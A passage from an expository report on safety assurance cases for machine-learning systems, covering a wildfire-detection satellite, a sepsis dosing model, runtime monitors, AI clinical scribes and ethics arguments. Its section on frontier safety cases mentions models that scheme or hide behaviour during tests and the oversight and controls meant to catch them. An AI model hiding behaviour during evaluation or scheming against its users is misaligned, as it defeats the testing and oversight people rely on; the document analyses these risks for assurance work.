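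| Missed fire | Alert the emergency services within 3 hours of the start | None |
| Missed fire | Identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite captures | Identify 95% of fires that meet an accepted brightness test |
| False emergency | No more false alerts than the existing service | No more than 52 false detections a month |

Another requirement is that the model meet these targets across different kinds of land, levels of cloud cover, fire sizes, seasons and times of day.

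The conversion from metres to pixels depends on the camera. Six pixels cover 180 metres in the Landsat-8 images the developers used for training. For the new satellites' camera, the published frame size and ground coverage imply 12 to 15 metres per pixel. If so, the six-pixel limit is stricter than it needs to be, but every fire will be about twice as many pixels wide as a fire of the same size in the training images.

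Hawkins and colleagues did not apply the three-hour limit to the model, because it depends on how often a satellite passes over and how fast the alert reaches the ground. They put the worst case with the existing service, NASA's FIRMS, at about 51 hours. But they excluded night from the conditions in which the model has to work, so a fire that starts at ten in the evening could burn until morning before the model was required to detect it. The model does affect whether the system meets the three-hour limit, and the assurance case should include an argument for how the system meets it after dark.

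The 95% requirement has a similar gap because it covers only the fires that the instrument captures. The satellite travels 7.14 kilometres a second and processes a frame every five seconds, so it moves about 36 kilometres between frames, but each frame covers at most 32.5 kilometres. If those figures are right, a single pass leaves strips of land unseen, and a fire in one of them would not count as a miss. The case for the whole system, which Hawkins and colleagues leave out of the paper, would have to address this.

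In the developers' own tests on 1,000 image tiles, the model missed eight fires and raised no false alarms. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that it found 99.2% of fires, but that figure divides the misses by all 1,000 tiles, some of which may have contained no fire. If fewer than 160 tiles contained a fire, the model's detection rate fell short of 95%.

A separate organisation then chose the verification images, and the model failed on every image of an urban area, producing large numbers of false detections. The developers had known that the labels in their training data sometimes marked hot city surfaces as fires, which may be the cause. Hawkins and colleagues responded by ruling out urban use. The developers' own tests had shown no sign of the problem, which illustrates why AMLAS requires independent verification.

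The last tests ran the software on hardware like the satellite's, using real images of Oregon. The testers had no reliable record of which fires were burning when each image was taken, so they judged the 921 detections by eye, in three ways.

| How the testers judged doubtful cases | Missed fires | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Generously | 0 | 0 |
| Moderately | 4 | 27 |
| Strictly | 7 | 96 |

The model easily met the 95% requirement on all three readings. On the strictest reading, it raised 96 false alerts, nearly twice the limit of 52, though Hawkins and colleagues say that it "marginally missed" the limit. The limit is also too lenient for Oregon alone, because FIRMS raises about 52 false alerts a month across the whole United States, out of about 5,000 detections. About 1% of FIRMS detections are false, compared with about 3% of the new model's on the moderate reading and about 10%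 on the strict one. A reviewer should not accept the false-alert claim on this evidence.

The project ended with a demonstration in a mission simulator, according to the University of York's *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)*. The "existing service" has since begun to improve, so a requirement to match it has to change too. A newer satellite, FireSat, photographed a small roadside fire in Oregon that other space-based systems had missed, as reported in International Fire and Safety Journal's *FireSat satellite captures first wildfire images for global fire monitoring*. Its operators designed it to detect fires 5 metres across, whereas the York case excludes fires smaller than 30 metres.

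### The sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they don't know the best doses. Several teams have tried to learn better doses from hospital records by reinforcement learning, in which a program looks for the actions that earn the most reward. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) took one of these programs and gave it 15 points if a patient was alive after 90 days and minus 15 otherwise, with smaller rewards before then for signs of recovery.

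Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers began with the clinical workflow, in which a doctor would choose a dose, see the model's recommendation and then make the final decision, and a nurse would give the drug. They asked what would happen if each step was missing, unnecessary, late or wrong. They identified six hazards with vasopressors and developed one in detail, a sudden change between two consecutive doses. A sharp drop can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can cause dangerously high pressure or an irregular heartbeat.

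The team traced this hazard to 19 possible causes, from a kinked drip line to test results from the wrong patient. Five were in the model: too little information about the patient, a crude reward, a badly chosen cost function, poor settings and unsuitable training data. The team turned each of these into a safety requirement, under a general requirement that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice".

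Jia and colleagues counted a change as sudden if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and checked the records of 2,160 patients held out of training. The original model recommended at least one such change for 35% of these patients, whereas clinicians had made one for 3%.

The team made two alterations. They gave the model a new input, the change in dose since the previous step, and they added a penalty to the function that training minimises:

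λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for any change up to 0.75 and rises in proportion to the excess above that. The factor λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the model's other objectives.

| | Patients with a sudden change | Share of 2,160 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 | 3% |
| Original model | 756 | 35% |
| Modified model | 170 | 8% |

The hazard analysis had uncovered a serious fault in a published model. The team's modification removed more than three quarters of the sudden changes while adding little complexity.

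Jia and colleagues conclude that 8% is "close to clinician practice," but it is almost three times the clinicians' rate, and the requirement sets no numerical threshold. They could have avoided this dispute by setting one before they saw the results.

The threshold also leaves a loophole. The model chooses between five dose levels with typical values of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. Going from zero to the top level is a change of 0.786, which counts as sudden. Going from the second level to the top is a change of 0.746, which doesn't, although the effect on a patient's heart would be practically the same. The penalty doesn't discourage the second jump, and the published results don't show whether it became more common.

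In the safety case, Jia and colleagues claim that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis treatment "is controlled", but they develop the argument for only one vasopressor hazard, sudden dose changes. They leave the other five vasopressor hazards and the whole branch on fluids undeveloped. They argue that six barriers control sudden dose changes, including the design of the model, alarms on the infusion pump, and checks by doctors and nurses. Another barrier is a ranking of the patient features that matter most to the model, intended to help doctors judge its advice. The ranking shows which features affect whether the model recommends any vasopressor, not how much, so it does little to help a doctor spot a dangerous jump in dose.

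The study could not show that the modified model would help patients, and Jia and colleagues don't claim that it did. No patient received a dose on the model's advice. Each patient's condition at each step resulted from the doses their doctors had given, so the records don't show how patients would have responded to the doses the model recommended. Jia and colleagues present the analysis as preparation for a clinical trial.

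### Clinical cases since then

The next year, some of the same researchers worked with the makers of a better-known sepsis model, the AI Clinician. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied parts of AMLAS to four hazards instead of one. The hazards were too little or too much of each treatment, in patients for whom that would be dangerous. They then retrained the model with a penalty of 30 points for every decision that met the definition of one of these hazards.

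Clinicians had made such decisions at 2.2% of about 984,000 decision points, and the retrained model made them at 1.9%, a relative reduction of 12%. The original AI Clinician, which had no safety training, already achieved about half of that improvement. Festor and colleagues measured these rates on the training data, so the figures are not independent verification in the AMLAS sense.

The definitions are open to question too. Most of the clinicians' "unsafe" decisions were to give little or no treatment to a patient with low blood pressure. Clinicians did this in 54% of such cases, so the label may well be wrong. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and they acknowledge that the data probably still included some patients at the end of life. They did not assess patient outcomes, and they left out the data and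 deployment stages of AMLAS.

A later paper, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, describes an experiment that used 24 patient scenarios to test how the AI Clinician's advice affects doctors' prescribing. It also notes that the AI Clinician's data divide each patient's stay into four-hour blocks. Jia and colleagues prepared their data in the same way, so a dose that a nurse raised gradually over an afternoon could count as a sudden change, while a sudden jump that was reversed within one block might not count at all.

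*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) builds an explicit safety limit into the learning process for a newer sepsis model. The limit, which the paper calls conservative, is a blood lactate level of 8.5 millimoles per litre. But lactate rises when tissues run short of oxygen, and doctors diagnose septic shock partly from a level above 2, so a patient at 8.5 is already gravely ill. A limit like this is easy to enforce, but justifying the number requires a hazard analysis.

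According to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a May 2026 review, most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment is still retrospective. The review treats such systems as acceptable aids to a doctor's decision but calls for stronger evidence before anyone uses them unsupervised. The 2021 study remains a useful example of how to find and reduce a hazard, but it is a poor guide to what current models can do.

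### Monitors and fallbacks

Penalizing dangerous outputs during training makes them rarer but doesn't rule them out, and tests cover only the conditions that someone thought of. Developers can add a runtime monitor, which is separate software that checks the system while it operates and triggers a fallback when a value passes a set limit. Festor and colleagues distinguish actions that keep a system in a safe state from corrections that return it to one.

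A monitor is often much simpler than the model it checks, and so easier to verify. For the sepsis model, a few lines of code could compare each recommended dose with the dose the patient is already receiving, and hide any recommendation that differs by more than a set amount. The doctor would then never see the model recommend a sudden change, however badly training had gone. Ordinary software testing could support that claim, along with evidence that the limit is right and the recorded dose is correct. Clinicians sometimes made large changes, perhaps for good reasons, so the monitor should withhold advice rather than suggest a smaller dose.

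Monitors also make errors. Suppose a model makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 are hazardous, and a monitor catches 90% of the hazardous ones but also stops 5% of the safe ones. The monitor reduces the number of hazardous recommendations that get through from 200 to 20, but it also raises 490 false alarms. Nearly three quarters of its alarms are therefore wrong, and staff may start to ignore them. The 90% figure also has to hold for the mistakes this model makes. If a car's monitor uses the same camera as its sign detector, fog can make both fail at once.

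*Safe AI* (2022) sketches a safety case for landing a spacecraft on an asteroid. The evidence combines conventional verification of the planning software, checks on the neural networks that interpret the camera images, and runtime monitoring of the most important safety properties. The monitoring matters because the developers cannot test the system on the asteroid in advance.

A fallback needs its own argument because it can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. A car that stops when it loses sight of the road is fairly safe on a side street but in great danger on a motorway. SACE therefore calls for evidence about the transition to the fallback as well as the state the system ends up in. For the wildfire satellites, the obvious monitor is a map that blocks alerts from urban areas, where the model failed every test. The fire service then has to know that a lack of alerts from Portland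 doesn't mean there are no fires, and it needs another way to find them.

Other monitors check whether the assurance case itself still holds. *ACCESS* (2024) argues for moving some assurance work from development to operation, because engineers cannot foresee everything an autonomous system will encounter. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) breaks a safety target for the whole system into numerical targets for its components, and proposes that engineers keep estimating the key quantities once the system is in use. If the estimates move outside the range assumed in the argument, engineers know which claim has lost its support.

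The choice of quantity affects how soon a hospital can detect a problem. Jia and colleagues suggest using operational data to test whether deaths from sepsis have changed. A hospital should track deaths, but they also vary with the season, the staffing and the mix of patients, and a real change could take months to show up. The share of patients for whom the model recommends a sudden change in dose is available every day. If that share rose from 8% to 15%, the hospital could switch the model off long before any effect on deaths became visible.

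## Systems built on general-purpose models

Unlike the developers of a stop-sign detector, a hospital that buys software built on a large language model does not choose the system's job, data or tests. A large language model is a general-purpose model, meaning that its makers trained it without one final use in mind. Often a different company turns it into a product. The ambient scribe, a popular product in medicine, listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to check and sign.

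Nobody has a full specification for such a product. Engineers train a language model to predict the next piece of text and find out afterwards what it can do. Lee and colleagues contrast this with aircraft and nuclear plants, whose designers work from precise specifications. A consultation also has no single correct note, because two good doctors would record different details.

The inputs are open-ended too. The stop-sign team could list 1,728 combinations of weather, lighting and damage, but nobody can list everything a patient might say. Clinicians can also type their own instructions. Version 2 of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* warns that users may unintentionally instruct a scribe to do things outside its intended purpose, such as suggesting a diagnosis.

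The hospital doesn't control updates either. The company that supplies a language model can change it without notice, whereas airlines can rely on certified flight software staying the same.

The harm an AI system can cause depends on how it is used. If an AI scribe leaves a patient's penicillin allergy out of a clinical note, the next doctor may prescribe penicillin.

### Joining the supplier's claims to the hospital's

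Habli and colleagues designed the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument to bring the parts of such a case together. It is a GSN pattern made of linked modules, each with its own top claim. SACE supplies the pattern for the system module, and AMLAS supplies the one for single-purpose models. For a scribe, the hospital and its suppliers might divide the work as follows.

| Module | Claim for a scribe | Who would argue it |
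|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Patients and staff share the benefits and remaining risks fairly | Hospital |
| System safety | The scribe, its users and the patient record system are together safe enough at this hospital | Hospital |
| Purpose-specific model | The drafting component meets its requirements, such as recording every allergy the patient mentions | Scribe company |
| General-purpose model | The underlying model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes | Model developer |

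An optional link joins the last two modules, because companies often adapt a general-purpose model to a specific job. With the links, a hospital can trace the hazard "missing allergy" to a requirement on the drafting component and then to a test. It can also see which of its own claims would fail if a supplier's claim were false.

The general-purpose module is the weakest part. Habli and colleagues adapted it from a framework by Clymer and colleagues for "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Under that framework, a developer argues that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers can vouch for it. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that such argument patterns are at an early stage and have not yet been independently scrutinized.

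Model developers' safety cases are about dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. Habli and colleagues accept that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any setting, and that developers should rule them out before anyone knows how customers will use the model. But a model with no dangerous capabilities could still leave out a patient's allergies. A hospital needs an argument about the deployed system, and the developer's case may contribute almost nothing to it.

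### The dispute over frontier safety cases

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) question whether frontier safety cases are really safety cases. They reconstruct the usual argument that, because safety-critical industries have used safety cases and have techniques that would work for frontier AI, frontier developers should write safety cases too. This argument holds only if developers adopt those techniques. If they borrow little more than the name, the nuclear industry's experience is no reason to trust the result. Feakins and colleagues grant that every paper they surveyed draws on the older literature in some form, but they find three large gaps.

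Frontier developers typically argue that a model is safe to release because tests at deployment found no dangerous behaviour. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and firing birds at it is only one check among many. The comparison is a little unfair, because engineers understand why a stronger blade survives a bird, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of language models. Lee and colleagues accept that AI safety cases will have to rely more on what a system does and less on how its makers designed it. But a model might hide behaviour during tests, which makes a clean result weak evidence by itself, so Feakins and colleagues are right to ask for more. They want development decisions on record too, but don't show how much those decisions would reduce the risk.

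Another objection is that assurance cases for frontier models neglect the rest of the life cycle. Developers could use a case to justify what they left out of the training data, or to argue whether a more capable design is worth having if it makes the model's reasoning harder to follow. After release, the case could cover monitoring until the model is retired.

The researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise had partly anticipated this. Clymer and colleagues wrote that their framework could be adapted to decide whether to continue training. Buhl and colleagues discuss steps across the whole life cycle, and Hilton and colleagues discuss development and risk assessment. Feakins and colleagues consider these passages too brief, so the disagreement is more about emphasis than principle. They also dislike Hilton and colleagues' idea of a separate "pretraining safety case", because it splits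 up a process whose steps affect one another. But the BIG argument, which Habli co-wrote, is also modular, and separate cases seem harmless if someone argues for the links between them.

The third gap is the lack of an argument linking evidence to a claim. In a published template for cyberattack risks, the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence. This criticism is sound because, although CAE allows authors to attach a test result directly to a claim, a claim this sweeping needs a reason to think that the tests would have revealed the ability if the model had it.

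For hospitals, the choice of hazards matters most. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, meaning "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Feakins and colleagues ask whether a known flaw, such as a badly specified goal, becomes a hazard only once it could do that much damage. No single error by an AI scribe could. The example Feakins and colleagues give wouldn't help a hospital much either, since its top claim is that the system does not lead to "catastrophic impact" and it covers only weapons and deceptive models.

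Researchers who work on frontier safety cases have since tried to use one as a customer would. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) played the staff of a fictional robot maker that wanted an AI coding agent built on Gemini 2.5, an older Google model. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly working against its users. The team hoped to reuse that case as part of the robot maker's own.

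The team could not rely on Google DeepMind's claim, which covered only use inside Google, where Google DeepMind could assume Google's own oversight. As Barrett and colleagues put it, a customer "acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". They also took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, while the robot maker's limit was $10 million. Some defeaters also remained unresolved. The team therefore changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more controls and evidence.

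Barrett and colleagues want model developers to supply what makers of railway and car components already provide: the conditions under which a safety claim holds, the known ways the component fails, and test results for an identified version. This would help hospitals more than a better argument about catastrophic risk. It would also address part of Feakins and colleagues' complaint, because it adopts an established technique as well as the name.

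### What goes wrong in clinical notes

An AI scribe can leave out something the patient said, invent something nobody said, or record something wrongly. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, none with a real patient, and found all three kinds of error. One note halved the prescribed dose of paracetamol. Another replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

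Some errors in AI-written notes are easy to spot, such as the Dutch note in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that turned the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient "reports no fun". Omissions are harder to spot because the doctor has to remember what should be there, and *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) treats them as a separate burden on the reviewer for this reason. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language may have no chance of catching an interpreter's mistake, and will probably approve a note that repeats it, having heard the same wrong translation. In the simulated encounters of *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, one scribe carried 11 of 20 such mistakes into the note and another carried 12.

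The published error rates look contradictory, partly because researchers count different things.

- Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had doctors in California rate 356 of their own drafts. They found omissions in 18% of drafts and inventions in 11.5%, and 5.3% had an error that risked serious harm if nobody corrected it. The drafts date from 2024, so newer products may do better.
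- Fox and colleagues found at least one error in 31% of 565 notes, most of them from August 2026. The figure falls to 25% without invented identities and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have avoided.
- Asgari and colleagues (2025), whose study had links to a scribe company, found inventions in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences.

A rate per sentence sounds much lower than a rate per note. If a note has 20 sentences and each has an independent 1.47% chance of containing invented information, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁰, or about 26%.

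The reviewers' instructions matter even more. Fox and colleagues used AI models as reviewers and told them to reject any suspected error they could reasonably dispute. One model confirmed 9.3% of a sample of suspected errors under that instruction and 79.0% of the same sample under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of the sampled notes contained an error.

The strict standard probably leaves out real mistakes. Two clinicians checked 13 suspected errors that the reviewers had rejected and 33 they had confirmed, without knowing which was which. They judged all 13 rejected ones genuine, along with 32 of the 33 confirmed ones. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may tend to agree with any suspected error they are asked to check. Even so, a hospital should not treat 31% as an upper limit, and it should compare two suppliers' error rates only if the same reviewers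 followed the same instructions.

### What a hospital can support itself

Hospitals in England now carry more of this burden. NHS England and the medical device regulator, the MHRA, told hospitals in a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), that some scribes are not medical devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Under version 2 of the guidance, summarising with generative AI would probably have made a scribe a device. NHS England published version 3 on 29 July 2026, the same day as the letter. Scribes intended to support diagnosis or treatment, or to take clinical actions automatically, are still devices.

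Hospitals remain responsible for using any scribe safely, whatever its legal status. The letter tells boards to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and manage changes, including when the model is updated. NHS England's list of suppliers gives limited reassurance, because suppliers certify themselves and officials checked only that the paperwork was complete under version 2. The rules may change again. *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare in October 2026. The United States is still consulting, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the Food and Drug Administration has received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper about generative AI in medical devices.

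NHS clinical safety standards already require a hospital to write its own safety case for an AI scribe. Suppose the top claim is that the scribe is acceptably safe for drafting outpatient notes that a clinician reviews before signing. The hospital could support only some of the claims that this one depends on.

| Claim | Can the hospital support it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in drafts stay below a set limit | Yes | A sample of drafts checked against recordings |
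| Clinicians correct serious errors before signing | Yes, with effort | Signed notes checked against recordings, and acted consultations with planted errors |
| The scribe copes with accents and interpreters | Partly | Acted consultations, plus local audits that may include few such patients |
| The scribe does not suggest diagnoses | Partly | The hospital's own attempts to make it do so, plus the supplier's account of its safeguards |
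| The version in use is the version the hospital tested | No | Version records from the supplier |
| The supplier tests each update before release | No | The supplier's test records |

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* points out that hospitals cannot inspect the proprietary models behind AI scribes, so they have to judge a scribe by its output.

The claim about clinicians deserves the most effort. Doctors in the California pilot used the scribe for 7,545 notes. If 5.3% of the drafts had a serious error, about 400 did. About 40 of these would end up in patients' records if doctors caught 90% of them, and about 200 if they caught half. The number of errors that reach the record depends as much on the share doctors catch as on the software, but neither Taylor and colleagues nor Fox and colleagues measured that share. If an assurance case supports the claim that "a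 clinician reviews every note" by citing a hospital policy, it shows only that clinicians are required to review the notes.

A hospital also can't learn how often doctors catch the AI scribe's errors by asking them to rate their own drafts, because a doctor who has forgotten that a patient mentioned weight loss won't notice that the scribe left it out. Somebody else has to compare the signed note with the recording, so the hospital must settle in advance how long it may keep recordings and what patients have agreed to.

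### After the model changes

An update can undermine every claim that rests on test results, and the hospital may not know about it. Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier for any of their three products, so they could record only the date of each note. In the contract, a hospital should ask for version identifiers and advance notice of updates.

The hospital won't learn much from auditing a few notes after each update. If serious errors affect 5.3% of drafts, a sample of 50 will contain two or three on average. If an update doubles the rate, the average rises to about five, but a sample of 50 from the old version would contain five or more about one time in eight by chance.

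A better method is to keep a fixed set of acted consultations and run it through every version of the scribe. Since the consultations stay the same, differences between the notes come from the software. A scribe can produce different notes from the same recording, so the hospital should run each consultation several times. Repeating the test every week would also help reveal unannounced updates.

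Live metrics can show what happens between tests, and Lee and colleagues describe work by Cârlan and colleagues that links these metrics to the claims in a safety case. For scribes, an easy metric is how much of each draft the doctor changes. In the California pilot, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words, and averages for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Doctors left 15% of the notes unedited.

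But a fall in editing could mean that the drafts have improved or that doctors have stopped reading them. Taylor and colleagues recommend watching both heavily edited and untouched notes for signs that doctors' vigilance is changing. The hospital would still need to check some untouched notes against recordings to tell which explanation is right.

Automated reviewers could check every note, but like doctors, they tend to miss omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which an AI checker agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in generated hospital summaries. But in a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), almost all the AI reviewers did little better than chance at noticing what a note had left out. A dashboard based on them could show a steady error rate even if an update doubled the number of missing allergies. One remedy is to list the facts in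 the transcript, then look for each one in the note. The hospital also has to keep the reviewing model and its instructions the same, or record when they change, since a new instruction alone can multiply the apparent error rate.

Reusable templates save hospitals from working all this out separately. Lee and colleagues propose templates in which the author states the setting and assumptions behind each claim, along with the events that should trigger a review. NHS England plans to publish example hazard logs and safety cases for scribes during 2026 and 2027. But hospitals might copy a template's assumptions along with its structure. If a template says that clinicians catch serious errors, every hospital that uses it should have to fill in how often its own clinicians catch them.

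The case also needs a rule for the period between an update and the new test results. At Barrett and colleagues' fictional robot maker, an updated coding agent can't add code to the company's products until staff have revalidated it. A hospital could similarly suspend its AI scribe after an update and have doctors type or dictate their notes until the new version passes. This is possible only if the supplier announces updates in advance and the hospital hasn't already filled the time the scribe saved with extra appointments.

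## Ethical acceptability as a claim

Suppose the AI scribe passes all its tests, and the hospital fills the time it saves with extra appointments. More patients see a doctor and all of them are safe, but the doctors have a harder day and nobody asked them about it. A safety case has no place for the doctors' complaint, because the scribe has injured nobody. It also has no place for the benefit to the extra patients.

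Both belong in an argument that using the scribe is *ethically acceptable*. Safety is part of it too, since needless injury is wrong. But the author also has to show who benefits, who bears the burdens and how much say they had. Much of that evidence has to come from people outside the engineering team.

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) presents a detailed template for such a case, called PRAISE, in GSN. The template later became the basis of the ethics module in the BIG argument.

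### A decision nobody could reasonably reject

The top claim in PRAISE is that using the system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in its intended context. Porter and colleagues define this to mean that affected stakeholders "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". They chose a claim about use because it is the broadest option. Careful users can't make up for unethical development, and people can still misuse a well-designed system.

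The word "reasonably" is needed because people can object to anything. The test comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who asked what people could reject if they were looking for terms that others with the same aim could accept. A taxi firm that opposes robotaxis only to keep its fares high is not looking for such terms. A wheelchair user who objects that the new cars have no ramps, unlike the taxis they replace, has a complaint that the operator must answer.

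Even with good overall results, the triage tool would therefore still have to satisfy the minority group, whose urgent cases it missed more often than the old process did.

### How PRAISE divides up the argument

Porter and colleagues organise the argument around four principles from medical ethics: do good, do no unjustified harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. They found that these cover most of the values in the more than 80 sets of AI principles that public and private bodies published between 2014 and 2019. A separate confidence argument justifies the choice of principles.

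Three modules each produce a table:

- **Benefits.** For each group, the author lists the benefits, how likely they are and how much they matter to that group. Someone has to keep checking that the benefits arrive, because, in a line the paper quotes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".
- **Unjustified harm.** The author lists the hazards for each group, with their likelihood and severity, and shows that safeguards will control them for as long as the system is in use. The table records the residual risks.
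- **Human autonomy.** This module covers only the people most directly exposed to the system. The author argues that it does not unduly nudge them, does not deceive them, responds to the things they would want it to respond to, operates with their informed consent, and lets them stop or avoid it if it goes wrong. The table records the constraints that remain.

In the justice module, the author then compares the tables across groups in three stages. In the first, the author has to establish that no group bears only risk, that no group bears risk for a minimal benefit without compensation, and that nobody at risk has their autonomy unduly constrained. If the developers can't meet all three conditions by changing the system or its surroundings, Porter and colleagues provisionally assume that deploying the system would be unacceptable.

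In the second stage, the author argues that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. In the third, a mixed team discusses the remaining distribution with the affected stakeholders, or representatives they trust. They move back and forth between their judgements about the case, ethical principles, and technical, legal and financial facts, and propose changes until everyone can endorse the result. The philosopher John Rawls called this end point reflective equilibrium.

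The method does not add up scores at any stage. Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ethics in conversation* that a patient's health, a doctor's professional skill and a limit on somebody's choices have no common scale. Leaving out a single total is more honest than giving one, but it also means that two competent teams could fill in identical tables and reach different verdicts.

A further module, on transparency, supports all the others. It requires the author to give people enough information about the system and the decisions behind it, and that information must be true, relevant and clear.

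### The robotaxi, group by group

Porter and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an imaginary robotaxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. The effects they describe, sorted by group, fill the three tables roughly as follows.

| Group | Benefits | Residual risks | Constraints on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and perhaps cheaper travel | Injury, stress, loss of privacy | The car may pick up people they would rather avoid |
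| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, stress, being filmed | They can't each give consent, and may have to change their habits |
| Human taxi drivers | None listed | Loss of work | They need a way to avoid a car that malfunctions |
| Workers who build and run the cars | Pay | Exploitation in the supply chain | None specified |
| Developer and operator | Profit | Financial, legal and reputational losses | Not applicable |
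| City council | Efficiency, lower costs | None specified | Not applicable |

The first condition is not met for the taxi drivers, who bear risk and get nothing in return. Porter and colleagues propose retraining or redeploying them. The second condition may not be met for pedestrians if the cars are only slightly safer than the ones they replace, in which case the operator has to increase the benefit or offer another. Nobody can ask every pedestrian for consent, so Porter and colleagues would accept consent from a trustworthy regulator on their behalf.

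The second stage covers differences within the groups. Disabled passengers may be unable to use the cars at all. Residents on low incomes may have to travel further to find affordable transport if the new service displaces what they use now. In the final discussion, residents might accept the service on condition that the council publishes air-quality readings and reconsiders the scheme if air quality falls below an agreed standard. They might also ask for privacy guarantees and changes to the streets to protect vulnerable pedestrians.

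The result depends heavily on how the author divides people into groups. Porter and colleagues group taxi drivers with pedestrians and residents in their list of those who bear risk. As a group, these people gain safer streets and cleaner air, so no group appears to bear only risk, and the drivers' problem is hidden. An author should therefore have to justify the grouping, and anyone with a distinct complaint should be able to ask for a separate row.

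The tables can also leave people out entirely. Porter and colleagues ask whether a case should cover the people who mine the minerals, the workers who label training images and the generations who will live with the environmental effects. They warn that a narrow scope can become "wilful myopia", but they don't say how wide the scope should be.

Whether the drivers' rejection would be reasonable is also debatable. Cities don't usually compensate taxi drivers when they open a tram line, and many people would regard losing customers to a better service as ordinary bad luck, though PRAISE is stricter. The drivers' case is stronger if the council saves money by inviting the robotaxis in, since it could then spend some of the savings on retraining.

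### Harms beyond physical injury

PRAISE covers physical injury and at least five other kinds of harm. It also covers discrimination, which needs its own argument. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet settled how to measure most of these harms, so the evidence below is a starting point.

| Harm | Examples | Evidence that could support a claim about it |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Addiction, anxiety, trauma | The same questionnaire before and after launch, both in the area served and in a similar area without the service |
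| Economic | Job losses, very low pay for labelling images | Local drivers' earnings before and after launch, independent audits of suppliers |
| Privacy | Filming of passers-by, misuse of personal data | Records of what the cars store and who has viewed it, attempts by testers to identify people in the footage |
| Societal | Widespread surveillance, social division, damage to essential infrastructure | Counts of police requests for footage, studies of what a service shows to different users, simulated outages |
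| Environmental | Energy used in training, mining of rare-earth metals, pollution in use | Metered electricity, an assessment covering manufacture to disposal, roadside air monitors |

Privacy claims are probably the easiest to support because the operator controls most of the relevant facts. For example, an auditor can check in an afternoon whether the operator deletes street footage within 24 hours. Claims about anxiety or earnings need a baseline measured before the cars arrive.

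Claims about society are the hardest, because the harm often comes from many systems together. A city could have twenty camera networks whose operators each truthfully claim, in an assurance case, that their network adds little to surveillance, and residents could still be unable to go anywhere unobserved. Each operator can reasonably claim that it limits who sees its own footage, but a claim about surveillance across the city needs evidence from the other nineteen networks.

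A figure also needs the right comparison. The cleaner air in the robotaxi example comes from efficient vehicles, and electric taxis with human drivers might provide it just as well. If the council could have chosen those taxis instead, cleaner air doesn't belong in the argument for removing the driver.

Most of these harms have no accepted limit like the Health and Safety Executive's figures for the risk of death. A developer can measure a rise in residents' anxiety precisely and still have no agreed way to decide whether it is tolerable. As with the agreed air-quality standard in the robotaxi example, the people affected could help to decide before launch what the limit should be and what will happen if the service exceeds it.

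### Dora, the telephone assistant

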